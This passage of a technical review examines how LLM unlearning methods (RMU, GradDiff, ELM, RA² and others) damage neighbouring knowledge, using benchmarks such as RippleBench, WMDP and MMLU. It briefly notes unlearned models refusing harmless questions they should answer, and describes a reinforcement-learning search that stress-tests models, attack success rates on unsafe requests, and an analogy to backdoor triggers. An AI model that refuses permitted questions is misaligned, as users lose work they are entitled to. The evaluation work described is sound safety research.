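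The finished set has 352,961 different questions on 70,706 topics, with roughly 2,600 to 2,750 at each distance, compared with 166 virology questions in MMLU. At 70% accuracy, 2,700 independent questions give a standard error of 0.9 points, compared with 3.9 for Zephyr-7B's virology score. Because the questions come in groups of five from the same article, the error could rise to about 2 points in the worst case, which is still small enough to detect a moderate loss.

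### What the curves look like

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on the open chat model Llama3-8B-Instruct, using unlearned versions that another group had released. They plot most of their results as curves, so the descriptions below mainly cover the shapes of those curves.

| Method | What it does during unlearning | Loss on RippleBench-Bio |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Raises prediction error on forget data while holding it down on retain data | More than 25% near the target, and large at every distance |
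| TAR | Trains against a simulated attacker who tries to fine-tune the knowledge back | More than 25% near the target, and large at every distance |
| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject | Recovers smoothly with distance |
| RMU | Scrambles activations on hazardous text | Grows steadily as unlearning continues |
| RMU+LAT | Adds adversarial disturbances to the activations during RMU | Moderate near the target, with less spread |
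| RR | Redirects activations on hazardous text to unrelated directions | Moderate near the target, almost none far away |
| PB&J | Removes the activation directions linked to the topic | Moderate near the target, almost none far away |
| RepNoise | Pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise | Follows the general pattern of a drop and partial recovery |

The 25% is relative to the base model's accuracy, which is high and fairly level at all distances. With every method, accuracy drops most near the seed topics and generally recovers further out, though some loss remains beyond rank 50. In the influenza example, topics at that distance already include the common cold.

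GradDiff and TAR, unlike the rest, seem to cause general damage. A model that has got much worse at questions about databases and films would probably also score lower on MMLU. The curve is more useful for a method such as ELM, whose losses shrink with distance from the hazardous topic and would largely average out in a broad test.

It is harder to judge how much of this shape comes from the method itself. Rinberg and colleagues also tested each method at eight checkpoints, copies of the model saved during unlearning. Methods that removed more near the target also lost more at ranks 50 and 500. Some of the difference between TAR and RR may therefore come from how strongly each group applied its method, and TAR might look more like RR if applied more gently. The clearest sign of a real difference between methods is that ELM's accuracy dropped early and then partly recovered at later checkpoints,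 while RMU's only declined.

There is good evidence that the curves for ELM carry over to other base models. Rinberg and colleagues repeated the ELM experiment on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B, and the profiles were nearly identical across the four model families. The evidence for RMU is weaker because the additional RMU runs they list are on Zephyr-7B only, although a caption describes the RMU comparison as covering four families too.

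### Why the far end of the curve probably looks too bad

The same article can be close to one WMDP topic and far from another. An article on rhinoviruses might come 80th in the list for influenza and 700th in the list for a plant toxin. For simplicity, Rinberg and colleagues count its questions at both distances. Their 352,961 questions appear about 2.7 million times on the curve, so the average question is counted at nearly eight distances.

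This includes some of the damage near the target in the averages further out. In an invented example, a tenth of the questions at rank 600 also lie within rank 50 of another WMDP topic, and those questions lose 30 points while the rest lose nothing. The curve would then show a 3-point loss at rank 600, even though topics far from every WMDP topic were unaffected.

Ranking also doesn't account for how many articles a topic has. Wikipedia has so many articles on influenza that the 400th-nearest may still be closely related, while the 50th-nearest article to a more obscure topic may already be unrelated. Ambiguous names also cause errors. The article ranked nearest to the herbicide Agent Orange is about a music album of the same name.

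Giving each article its smallest distance to any seed topic, an option Rinberg and colleagues mention, would easily remove the first of these biases. Until someone does that, the curves are good evidence that loss falls with distance but weaker evidence of how far it spreads. For ELM, RR or PB&J, a small loss at rank 500 could be mostly an artefact.

### The bomb next door

One of their findings seems to conflict with this. The unlearned models do badly on the WMDP-Bio questions but much better on the generated questions at distance 1, which cover the closest Wikipedia article. Rinberg and colleagues call this gap the "bomb-next-door" and conclude that current methods suppress the specific WMDP examples more than the concepts behind them.

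If unlearning makes a model forget the test items but keep the neighbouring knowledge, the model has lost little that a virologist needs, and it is more dangerous than its low WMDP score suggests.

However, the comparison changes both the topic and the kind of question. Experts wrote the WMDP questions to test advanced knowledge, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the others from encyclopaedia articles. B or C is the correct answer to 81.7% of the generated questions, so a model that knew nothing and chose between B and C at random would score about 41%, well above chance. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this imbalance doesn't affect their deltas, because both models face the same questions. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change the model's preference for particular letters, and a model that no longer understands a question may well default to one letter.

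A study on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, was meant to rule out an artefact. Workers answered a sample of generated questions, half of the time with the extracted facts in front of them. On the WMDP-based sample they scored 75.8% with the facts and 47.6% without, and their accuracy didn't fall with distance. So the facts help people answer the questions, and the questions are about equally good at rank 1 and rank 1,000. But the workers never compared the generated questions with WMDP's own, and the gap depends on that comparison. They also saw only questions that Claude had rated as easy, because the specialist ones were too hard for them, and no experts checked the answer keys on a large scale.

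The dataset already allows a better test because it includes 2,466 generated questions on the seed topics themselves, at distance 0. If an unlearned model fails WMDP's anthrax questions but passes the generated ones, then the style of question explains much of the gap. If it fails both but passes the questions on the next article, the narrow-forgetting explanation looks much stronger.

The gap also doesn't fit well with Li and colleagues' results, in which RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's knowledge of textbook virology to the level of guessing, at least as measured by WMDP-Bio. I think the most likely explanation for the mismatch is that the nearest Wikipedia article is often not about science.

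For the seed topic *2001 anthrax attacks*, the seven closest articles include ones on the 2003 ricin letters, the 1995 bombings in France and a data leak at the genetics company 23andMe. A model that has lost its knowledge of microbiology can still recall facts about such events, such as when a letter arrived. Distance 1 on RippleBench is therefore a poor stand-in for an adjacent domain such as ordinary virology.

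Both pairs of results also depend on which distances people can recognise. Mechanical Turk workers agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one article came from the top ten and the other from far down the list, but they did no better than chance when both came from far down. Broad bands of distance are therefore meaningful, but the difference between rank 300 and rank 600 may not be.

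### Looking for holes one question at a time

Ko and colleagues asked for written answers, which neither RippleBench nor MMLU requires. They define a knowledge hole as a prompt that meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The base model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget data doesn't contain the answer.

The fourth condition separates unintended loss from the removal the developer wanted. If the forget data includes an explanation of what COVID-19 is, even a harmless question about COVID-19 can't count as a hole.

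They first made a set of questions they call adjacent probes. For RMU, they took 200 passages from the WMDP biology forget data and had a language model write five questions about terms in each, 1,000 in all. They told it to test general, safe knowledge, preferably on the boundary between general biology and expert virology, and gave "What is cytomegalovirus (CMV)?" as an example. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to discard invalid questions and any that the forget data could help answer, which left 105.

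The unlearned model was the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. GPT-4o mini graded each answer from 1 to 10. For comparison, Ko and colleagues ran three other methods on Mistral-7B and tested them with 161 adjacent questions. Those methods had a different task, unlearning 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drug abuse and weapons. Two of them, LLMU and GAKL, train the model to predict the forget data badly, and the third, NPOGD, treats that data as examples of answers to avoid.

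| Method | Adjacent grade, before | Adjacent grade, after | Answers graded 1 | Average of the other answers | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.85 | 4.50 | 45.7% | 7.4 | 0.585 | 0.574 |
| LLMU | 7.26 | 3.45 | 38.5% | 5.0 | 0.535 | 0.512 |
| GAKL | 7.26 | 2.26 | 75.2% | 6.1 | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| NPOGD | 7.26 | 3.66 | 31.7% | 4.9 | 0.535 | 0.536 |

The column for the other answers is calculated from the published figures. For RMU, 48 of the 105 answers got the lowest grade. For the overall mean to be 4.50, the remaining 57 must average about 7.4, close to the base model's 7.85.

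After RMU, close to half of the answers on adjacent topics were worthless and the rest were nearly as good as before. This fits how RMU works, since it mostly disrupts the model on text that resembles the forget data. LLMU and NPOGD damaged answers more evenly, and those that were not worthless still fell well below the original standard.

The failures under RMU are breakdowns of language more than mistakes about biology. Ko and colleagues also graded relevance, accuracy, completeness, fluency and consistency on a scale of 1 to 5, and each fell by 1.9 to 2.0 points. When they asked how virology relates to fields such as medicine and biochemistry, the model replied with disconnected fragments of words and symbols.

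None of this is visible in the general benchmarks. MMLU fell by 1.1 points, MT-Bench fell from 7.26 to 6.96, and scores on ARC-easy (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) hardly changed. The contrast is greater for NPOGD, whose MMLU score rose by 0.1 points while its adjacent grade halved.

### A search that rewards failure

Ko and colleagues then trained a second language model, Llama-2-7B, to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that receive a higher numerical reward. Llama-2-7B started from the adjacent questions and a set of questions based on the retain data.

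For each question, GPT-4o mini looked at the question and the unlearned model's answer. A valid question with a gibberish answer earned 10, an invalid question earned 0, and anything else earned more the worse the answer was. The full reward for a question $q$ with answer $r$ was roughly

$$J(q,r) + \lambda_{ng}N_{ng}(q) + \lambda_s N_s(q)$$

where $J$ is the judge's reward, and the two $N$ terms are bonuses for questions that differ from earlier ones in wording and in meaning. Further terms kept the question-writer from drifting too far from ordinary language and encouraged it to keep exploring. Without the bonuses, it could have found one failing question and repeated it.

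Ko and colleagues kept every question that earned the full 10 during training, which gave 1,627 for RMU. They discarded invalid questions and those answerable from the forget data, leaving 359, then removed near-duplicates, leaving 75. The unlearned model's answers to these 75 averaged 1.04, and 74 (98.7%) got the lowest grade. The base model averaged 7.75 on the same questions.

The best-known figure in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is failure on "up to 98.7%" of test cases, which the abstract leads with.

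The figure is accurate, but it isn't a failure rate in the usual sense. The questions were chosen because the model had already failed them, so the figure mostly measures whether the model fails them again.

Retesting selected failures gives almost the same result for any real failure rate above zero, provided the failures are stable. In an invented example, an unlearned model fails one ordinary biology question in 1,000. Someone who tries 100,000 questions will find about 100 failures, and nearly all of them will recur on a second attempt. The retest would show a failure rate close to 100%, just as it would for a model that fails half of them.

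Even the share of attempts that succeeded wouldn't give a usable rate, because the question-writer kept getting better at finding failures during training. Ko and colleagues trained it for 50 rounds of 128 episodes. If each episode produced one question, about a quarter of the 6,400 questions earned the full reward.

The search does show that the holes are real, roughly where they are, and that there are enough of them for a fairly small search to find. RMU's 75 questions are nearly all about viruses, vaccines, diagnostics and epidemiology, even though many of the starting questions came from general Wikipedia text. With LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, the search also found failures in cooking, folklore and entertainment. The holes found in RMU are therefore mostly close to the hazardous topic, although Ko and colleagues describe latent holes as lying beyond its immediate neighbourhood. This agrees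 with RippleBench's finding that the loss declines with distance, but the search is rewarded for easy failures and may miss rarer ones elsewhere.

### How often does RMU fail on adjacent questions?

The 45.7% from the adjacent probes is a much better estimate of frequency because Ko and colleagues wrote those questions without reference to any model's answers. With 105 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 55%. Even about 36% would be a serious loss for anyone who uses the model for biomedical questions.

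But every probe behind this rate contains a term from the forget data, and the instructions favoured terms near the boundary with expert virology. Students and doctors probably ask many biology questions that contain no such term, and the failure rate on those could be much lower. The filter, however, may have lowered the measured rate. It removed almost nine-tenths of the questions because they were judged invalid or because the forget data could help answer them, and some of those were presumably harmless questions on which RMU does even worse.

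GPT-4o mini helped select the questions and graded the answers, so any quirk it has could affect both. This matters less for the main RMU result, which depends on little more than telling gibberish from a normal answer, an easy task. Subtle errors are harder to catch. The judge had no reference answers and may have given a 7 to fluent replies that were wrong, in which case the real loss is larger.

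Ko and colleagues checked the judge in a separate LLMU experiment that updated all of the model's weights. Three OpenAI models graded the answers, and their average scores fell by a little over 2 points after unlearning, from 7.33, 7.61 and 7.95 to 5.24, 5.45 and 5.78. Scores varied far more between repeated runs than between judges, with a standard deviation of about 2 points across runs. The RMU results come from a single released model, so another RMU run with a different random direction could do noticeably better or worse on the same 105 questions.

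The choice of models also limits these findings. Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama 3 and Yi-34B all date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards. In Li and colleagues' results, the loss has no clear trend with size, since Yi-34B lost as much virology as Zephyr-7B while Mixtral lost less. The failure rate in the models that companies now serve could be higher or lower than 45.7%.

RMU seems to do moderate damage near the target on RippleBench's multiple-choice questions and catastrophic damage on the adjacent probes, which ask for written answers. The difference may arise because a model can pick a plausible letter without being able to write a coherent paragraph, or because the two sets cover different topics. Both groups tested an RMU version of Zephyr-7B, so having one such model answer the RippleBench questions both by letter and in writing would help separate these explanations.

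### The same pattern in models that read images

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowledge holes also appear in models that take images as well as text. The researchers unlearned unsafe image-and-question pairs, on subjects such as weapons, fraud and hate speech, from two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. This target is broader than hazardous knowledge, so the experiment tests for knowledge holes but does not repeat the WMDP experiment.

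Their probes are about everyday tasks and share only the form of the forgotten answers. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, removed the harmful content from an answer, kept its sentence patterns or step-by-step layout, and built a new request around them. One probe describes the first steps of making a bath bomb, including packing a powder tightly into a mould, and asks for the remaining steps. Another asks for ways to open a stubborn jar. The researchers inspected all 800 probes by hand.

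In the table, attack success is the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfils, MMVet is a general test of ability with images, and quality is the average grade out of 10 that GPT-4o gave the answers to the 800 probes. KL-Min resembles GAKL, and PO trains the model to reply to forget questions with a version of "I don't know".

| Model | Method | Attack success | MMVet | Quality on benign probes |
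|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 65.00% | 23.80 | 7.17 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RMU | 0.00% | 25.32 | 1.47 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | PO | 5.43% | 23.39 | 3.96 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | KL-Min | 60.30% | 24.19 | 2.85 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | NPO | 0.00% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 17.00% | 47.25 | 7.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | RMU | 0.00% | 44.26 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | PO | 5.61% | 56.85 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | KL-Min | 24.83% | 53.14 | 7.13 |
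| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | NPO | 0.00% | 0.00 | 1.02 |

After unlearning with RMU, LLaVA's quality on harmless household questions fell from 7.17 to 1.47, while its MMVet score rose slightly. Another general test did show a loss, with LLaVA's score falling from 39.56 to 31.69 on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their photographs. NPO ruined both models, and their MMVet scores clearly showed it.

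You et al. conclude that holes are a systematic result of unlearning, whatever the model or method. KL-Min on Qwen is an exception, with quality almost unchanged at 7.13. But attack success rose from 17.00% to 24.83%, so the method preserved the model's usefulness without removing the hazardous knowledge. On LLaVA, KL-Min badly damaged benign answers and barely reduced attack success.

The researchers wrote these probes without looking at which ones the models failed, so the averages avoid the selection problem behind the 98.7%. But the averages still cover only prompts built to resemble the forget data. The paper also introduces its own method, which gives the researchers less reason to tune the rival methods carefully. On LLaVA, their method kept quality at 7.07 with attack success at 0%, so damage on this scale isn't inevitable for that model. On Qwen it failed, leaving attack success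 at 80.33%.

The bath-bomb probe also reveals a gap in RippleBench, which orders articles by how close their subject matter is to the target topic. An article on bath bombs would rank near the bottom for almost any weapons topic, among the unrelated material where losses should be small. But a model that has learned to break down at certain phrasings could still fail on bath-bomb questions worded like hazardous ones.

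## Do harmless questions still get answers when the prompt mentions the hazardous field?

An unlearned model can also fail a question whose answer it still knows because something else in the prompt sounds like the hazardous field. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show this in *RA²* by asking which pigment makes plants green. Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU answered chlorophyll. When they added a note above the question that it came from a biosecurity risk review and that nobody wanted operational instructions, the model replied "This is a saaaa". A version unlearned with RMU plus latent adversarial training (RMU-LAT, which disturbs the activations during unlearning so that the forgetting holds up better) also answered the plain question but produced slashes and stray words when the note was added.

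Ordinary tests can't show this kind of loss, because very few of their prompts mention pathogens or exploits. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran RMU on Zephyr-7B and then gave it eight general tests, covering common sense, school science, reading and truthfulness. No score fell by more than 0.8 points. The MMLU score of the same group's RMU model fell from 56.8 to 47.3 when one virus name appeared among the answer options.

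### Ordinary utility, utility in hazardous context, and the gap

Ling and colleagues call the missing quantity forget-adjacent utility. "Adjacent" refers to the text around the question. The question itself can be about accounting or algebra, so this loss is separate from the loss of virology facts on ordinary prompts.

Let $f$ be the unlearned model, $x$ a harmless question with correct answer $y$, and $s$ the score for the model's reply (1 for the right option, 0 otherwise). Utility on ordinary prompts is the average score:

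$$U_{\text{ret}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[s(f,x,y)\big]$$

For the second quantity, take a piece of context $c$ from the hazardous field and a rule $T$ for adding it to the question, such as putting it in front. The rule must leave the question and its harmless answer unchanged. Then

$$U_{\text{adj}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[s(f,T(x;c),y)\big], \qquad \Delta_{\text{adj}}(f) = U_{\text{ret}}(f) - U_{\text{adj}}(f)$$

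A large gap $\Delta_{\text{adj}}$ means that the model can answer the question but stops doing so when the prompt mentions the hazardous field. Extra context may change any model's score, though, including the base model's, so it is fairer to measure damage by comparing the unlearned model with the base model on the same altered prompts.

### Three ways to add the context

Ling and colleagues use three tests, all built on MMLU questions:

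- **An inserted term.** One wrong option becomes "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. A question on what a keloid is, for example, keeps its right answer (a firm mass of scar tissue) and gains the virus as option D. Dang and colleagues used this test before them, and credit it to earlier work by Thaker and colleagues.
- **A WMDP item first.** A complete WMDP question, with its options and answer, comes before the MMLU question, and only the MMLU answer counts. In their printed example, a question about telling natural epidemics from deliberate attacks precedes one on abstract algebra.
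- **Paired cues.** The same question appears twice, once under the label "general biology" and once under "biosecurity risk". Ling and colleagues call this test Bio-MNCP and report accuracy under the second label.

The table gives scores for Zephyr-7B in per cent. RA² is Ling and colleagues' own unlearning method.

| Model | Plain MMLU | Inserted term | WMDP item first | "Biosecurity risk" label |
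|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 56.4 | 51.5 | 29.4 | 50.0 |
| RMU-LAT | 57.5 | 46.5 | 24.6 | 42.2 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 55.7 | 43.0 | 56.2 |

The scores for the three unlearned models come from one run each. Ling and colleagues also trained each method ten times, and the averages are within about a point of these scores.

The WMDP item lowers accuracy the most. The base model drops only 2 points, so distraction explains little of RMU's fall from 56.4% to 29.4%. On these prompts, RMU loses 86% of the base model's margin above chance, RMU-LAT loses all of it, and RA² loses 42%. RMU's loss on harmless algebra and accounting questions is therefore about as complete as its loss on WMDP-Bio.

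Inserting the term raises the base model's score by 3 points, presumably because a virus is an obviously wrong answer to most questions. Measured by $\Delta_{\text{adj}}$, RMU loses 4.9 points and RA² loses 0.9. On the same prompts, they score 9.6 and 5.4 points lower than the base model.

The paired cues are the cleanest design but provide by far the weakest evidence. The scores move in steps of 1/64, which suggests a set of 64 questions. If so, the base model got 34 right, RMU 32 and RA² 36, and these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. RMU-LAT's 27 is more likely to reflect a real loss. Repeating the training ten times doesn't reduce the uncertainty much, because the questions stay the same.

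Ling and colleagues also found that each model's preferences among the four answer letters moved further from the base model's under the harmful label, "biosecurity risk", than under the harmless one, "general biology". The difference was 1.44 for RMU, 2.54 for RMU-LAT and 0.60 for RA². RMU's extra movement was seldom enough to change its answer.

RMU-LAT scores a point higher than RMU on plain MMLU and lower on all three altered tests. An evaluator who saw only the plain score would pick the more fragile model. The extra training that makes the forgetting persist may also make it easier to trigger, but nobody has tested that.

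### How typical is the gibberish?

The chlorophyll reply is probably an extreme case. Ling and colleagues had the models write out answers to 500 of the questions that follow a WMDP item, and counted replies that were empty, extremely short or highly repetitive. RMU produced no such replies, but its answers were worse than the base model's. Their word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 18.1, compared with 27.9 for the base model, 21.0 for RA² and 5.5 for RMU-LAT.

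A count of repetitive replies would miss those that are fluent but useless. For example, when asked which blood cells carry oxygen, with the same biosecurity note in the prompt, the RMU model began describing a group of people involved in accidents in 2019.

The size of the hidden loss also depends on how well the unlearning was tuned. On Qwen3-8B, RMU lowers plain MMLU from 72.9 to 57.3, so the ordinary test already shows serious damage. When a WMDP item comes before the question, the base model scores 73.0 and the RMU model 44.5. RA² scores 66.6 on plain MMLU and 50.6 after a WMDP item. The loss stays hidden mainly in runs like those on Zephyr-7B, where careful tuning kept the general score high.

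### Why harmless sentences set off the breakdown

RMU pushes the model's activations on every token of the forget text towards an arbitrary vector, whether or not the sentence contains anything dangerous, so the model learns to produce that vector in response to the field's vocabulary. A language model also interprets each word partly from the words before it. If a prompt mentions "biosecurity" and "pathogen" before asking about the pigment in a leaf, the later layers draw on the meaningless activations from those words while processing the question.

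The retain loss could in principle correct this, but in Wikitext a hazardous term seldom sits beside an unrelated question.

Dang and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, in which an attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a hidden trigger appears. Unlearning involves no attacker, but the forget text acts as the poisoned data, its words become the triggers, and the random vector is the planted response.

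They also give a simple mathematical account. Suppose that a hazardous term adds random noise with variance $\eta$ to the activations of a harmless question. To a first approximation, the change in the model's output is then

$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mathbf{0},\ \eta\, J^{\top}J\big)$$

where $J$ measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the activations. More noise means more scattered answers. For RMU this predicts that a longer target vector (a larger $c$ in its loss) makes the model more fragile, and in their experiments accuracy on the inserted-term test did tend to fall as $c$ rose. The assumption of small noise centred on zero fits RMU awkwardly, because RMU pushes in one fixed direction and often a long way. The prediction about $c$ would follow from almost any account in which hazardous words disturb the activations.

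Better evidence for the mechanism comes from an experiment in which Ling and colleagues reversed the direction of the push. RA² works as follows:

1. It collects activations from benign text and picks 5,000 of them, spread as widely as possible, to serve as anchors. It keeps updating them during training.
2. For each token of forget text, it finds the nearest anchors (three, for Zephyr-7B) and trains the model to turn the token's activation towards them.
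3. One layer higher, it holds the activations on benign text close to those of the frozen base model, much as RMU's retain loss does.

Hazardous text therefore comes to resemble some kind of benign text, which the later layers can still process. Ling and colleagues then trained with the same method at the same strength but flipped the sign, so that forget tokens moved away from the anchors.

| Direction of push | WMDP (average of bio and cyber) | Plain MMLU | Inserted term | WMDP item first |
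|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards benign anchors | 30.6 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 44.6 |
| Away from them | 29.2 | 57.2 | 24.9 | 25.9 |

The second model looks slightly better on the two standard measures, with a lower hazard score and a higher MMLU score. But when a virus name appears among the answer options, it gets only about a quarter of its answers right, about the rate expected from guessing. Since the two runs differ only in the sign of one term, this comparison is the clearest evidence that plain MMLU can miss the problem completely.

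### Prompts that mix two questions

The idea of putting the hazardous item and the harmless question in one prompt comes from *SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025). Its main experiments use TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, rather than hazardous knowledge. A Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters must forget some of the authors and remember the others.

Each test prompt contains one question about a forgotten author and one about a remembered author, in either order. The measure is the average score on the remembered questions minus the average score on the forgotten ones, with negative results set to zero. Perfect separation scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0.

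All ten methods did badly, and the best separation was 0.28 when the model had to forget 1% of the authors. One method trains the model to give every next word equal probability on forget questions. It scored 0.72 for usefulness and 0.97 for forgetting when the questions came one at a time, but 0.04 when they came together.

Jeung and colleagues found two kinds of failure. In one, methods that push the model away from the old answer without giving it a new one let the forgetting spread. Once a prompt mentions a forgotten author, accuracy on the remembered author drops as low as accuracy on the forgotten one. RMU is a method of this type, and the WMDP-item results look like the same failure.

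Models trained to give a fixed reply such as "I don't know" fail differently, because they learn to handle one question per prompt and go wrong with two. Given two questions about authors it was meant to remember, the model often refuses the second, although nothing in the prompt is on the forget list. Given two about authors it was meant to forget, it sometimes answers the first, which it had refused when asked alone. A test that only adds hazardous terms would miss the unnecessary refusals, since the layout of the prompt triggers them. Jeung and colleagues separated the two kinds of question much better by training on prompts that mix them, which suggests that the models fail partly because their unlearning data had no such prompts.

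### RA²'s lead over the other methods

Ling and colleagues designed the method that does best on these tests and also chose the tests. Two of the three tests come from other groups, which helps, but Ling and colleagues adapted the WMDP-item test and built the paired cues themselves. In each of the other two papers, the researchers also chose the test used to judge the remedy they proposed.

Much of RA²'s 13-point lead over RMU in Ling and colleagues' results may come from forgetting slightly less. Over ten runs, RA² averaged 29.5 on WMDP, against 27.6 for RMU. When they raised RA²'s strength until its WMDP score reached 28.1, its accuracy after a WMDP item fell to 32.6, only about 3 points above RMU's average. The same explanation doesn't apply to RMU-LAT, which scores 18 points lower than RA² at its normal strength even though the two forget about the same amount.

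In one comparison, NPO, which treats forget text as answers to avoid, scored 45.3 on the WMDP-item test against 41.8 for RA², with almost equal forgetting and a plain MMLU score 2.4 points lower. Adding RA²'s anchors to NPO gave 49.1, the better result on both tests. Dang and colleagues found the opposite ranking for NPO and RMU, with their two NPO variants scoring 29.4 and 43.2 on the inserted-term test, compared with 47.3 for RMU. The settings of a particular run evidently predict fragility better than the choice of method does.

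The comparison also leaves out Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), Dang and colleagues' remedy for the inserted-term problem. RNA adds a little random noise to the frozen model's activations on benign text, which serve as the target for the retain loss, so that the model learns to tolerate small disturbances. With RNA, the inserted-term score rose from 47.3 to 52.3 for RMU and from 43.3 to 56.6 for a variant of RMU that scales the target vector to each passage. The base model scores 59.8. RA² averages 56.9 in Ling and colleagues' runs, with a base score of 61.1, so the two remedies look about equal on this test. However, models trained with RNA recovered the hazardous knowledge faster when Dang and colleagues fine-tuned them on forget text.

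The standard deviations for RMU-LAT match those of another method, JensUn, to four decimal places in seven of eight columns, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. RMU-LAT's gaps are too large for this to change the conclusion.

### Would a real user write such a prompt?

Users are unlikely to type a bioterrorism quiz question before asking about field extensions, or to list a virus as an answer option in a question about scar tissue. Dang and colleagues assume that ordinary users will include hazardous terms by accident, but neither they nor Ling and colleagues counted how often this happens.

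Harmless questions in prompts that mention a hazardous field must come up constantly in some professions. A clinician might paste in a patient's notes, which mention a past SARS-CoV-2 infection, and ask for a kidney function calculation. A vaccine researcher who wants help with a statistics script will probably have named a pathogen somewhere in the file. A security engineer might paste in a log full of exploit names and ask for the times in a different format. None of them is asking for hazardous knowledge, but nearly every working prompt from the researcher or the engineer has this kind of context.

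The share of such prompts matters as much as the gap. If a fraction $p$ of a user's prompts has hazardous context, the accuracy that the user gets is

$$(1-p)\,U_{\text{ret}} + p\,U_{\text{adj}}$$

The RMU model scores 56.4% on plain questions and 29.4% on questions that follow a WMDP item. If we guess that 2% of an average user's questions and 80% of a vaccine researcher's come in prompts that mention the hazardous field, the average user gets 55.9% accuracy and would probably not notice the loss, while the researcher gets 34.8%.

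The WMDP-item score may overstate the loss for short prompts. RMU got perhaps two fewer questions right out of 64 when the prompt included a two-word label. Its score fell about 10 points with a single virus name and 26 with a full WMDP question. The three tests differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that the damage grows with the amount of hazardous vocabulary. If so, a clinician's one-line question would lose little accuracy, while a pasted research paper with dozens of such terms could reduce accuracy more than any of the tests did. Ling and colleagues say that results may differ for longer conversations and retrieved documents, which they didn't test.

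In real prompts, unlike in the tests, the context is relevant to the question. That could make the question easier or harder for the model to answer, and it would make it hard to tell this failure from the loss of adjacent facts. The unrelated MMLU questions are useful because they separate the two.

The evidence is weakest for the security engineer. The inserted term and the paired labels both come from biology, so a low score on them is little evidence of how a model would respond to a prompt full of exploit names. Repeating the inserted-term test with the name of a common hacking tool would take one change to the script.

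## Does retain data matched to the hazardous domain protect adjacent knowledge?

Unlearned models lose textbook virology, and they can break down on an unrelated question when the prompt also names a virus. Adding harmless text about viruses to the retain data might remedy both failures. RMU's retain loss acts only on the passages in that data, so Wikipedia articles on sport and history don't directly train the model to keep what it knows about influenza.

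Retain data from the hazardous field probably protects some adjacent knowledge, but it also makes the hazardous knowledge harder to remove. It isn't clear how the benefit compares with the drawback, because most experiments that use such data don't include an otherwise identical run without it.

### Why RMU trains on Wikitext

Li and colleagues collected two matched retain corpora, one for biology and one for computing, but then found that RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge". They switched to Wikitext and released the two unused corpora for others to try.

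Later in the same paper, they say that using Wikitext as the retain data contributed to the loss of virology and computer security knowledge, because RMU couldn't determine exactly what to unlearn and what to keep. They encourage others to use the subject corpora to make unlearning more precise, although those corpora had weakened forgetting in their own runs. They give no scores for those runs. If matched text had reduced forgetting by a few points and preserved most of the virology knowledge, many developers would accept the tradeoff.

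A simplified version of RMU's loss shows why close text causes trouble. Suppose that a term produces the same activation $m_0$ in hazardous and benign passages, and that it makes up a share $g$ of the forget text and a share $f$ of the retain text. The forget loss pulls its activation $m$ towards the meaningless vector $c\mathbf{u}$, and the retain loss pulls it back towards $m_0$:

$$g\,\|m - c\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \alpha f\,\|m - m_0\|^2$$

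The minimum is at

$$m^* = m_0 + \frac{g}{g+\alpha f}\,(c\mathbf{u} - m_0)$$

The fraction is how far the activation moves towards the meaningless vector. With Zephyr-7B's $\alpha$ of 1200, the activation for a term that makes up 1% of the forget text moves the whole way if the term never appears in the retain text, 8% of the way if it makes up 0.01% of the retain text, and less than 0.1% of the way if it makes up 1% of it.

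The calculation simplifies real training, in which the model can't set each activation separately, the same word produces different activations in different sentences, and RMU stops after a few hundred batches. But it suggests that a small overlap can block unlearning when $\alpha$ is this large. $\alpha$ would have to fall to about 11 for the term in the example to move 90% of the way. It is unclear whether Li and colleagues retuned $\alpha$ when they tried the subject corpora. If they didn't, their comparison made matched data look worse than it is.

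The same formula describes the damage RMU does when its retain data is Wikitext. Specialist words such as "capsid" (the protein shell of a virus) are rare in a general encyclopaedia, so the retain loss does little to counter the forget loss on them, whether the surrounding sentence is dangerous or not.

### What the subject corpora contain

The biology retain corpus is a sample of PubMed papers from across general biology. Li and colleagues left out the papers in the forget data and any that matched keywords based on the topics of the WMDP biology questions. For the computing corpus, they searched GitHub for six terms: data structures, databases, computer architecture, operating systems, web development and systems programming.

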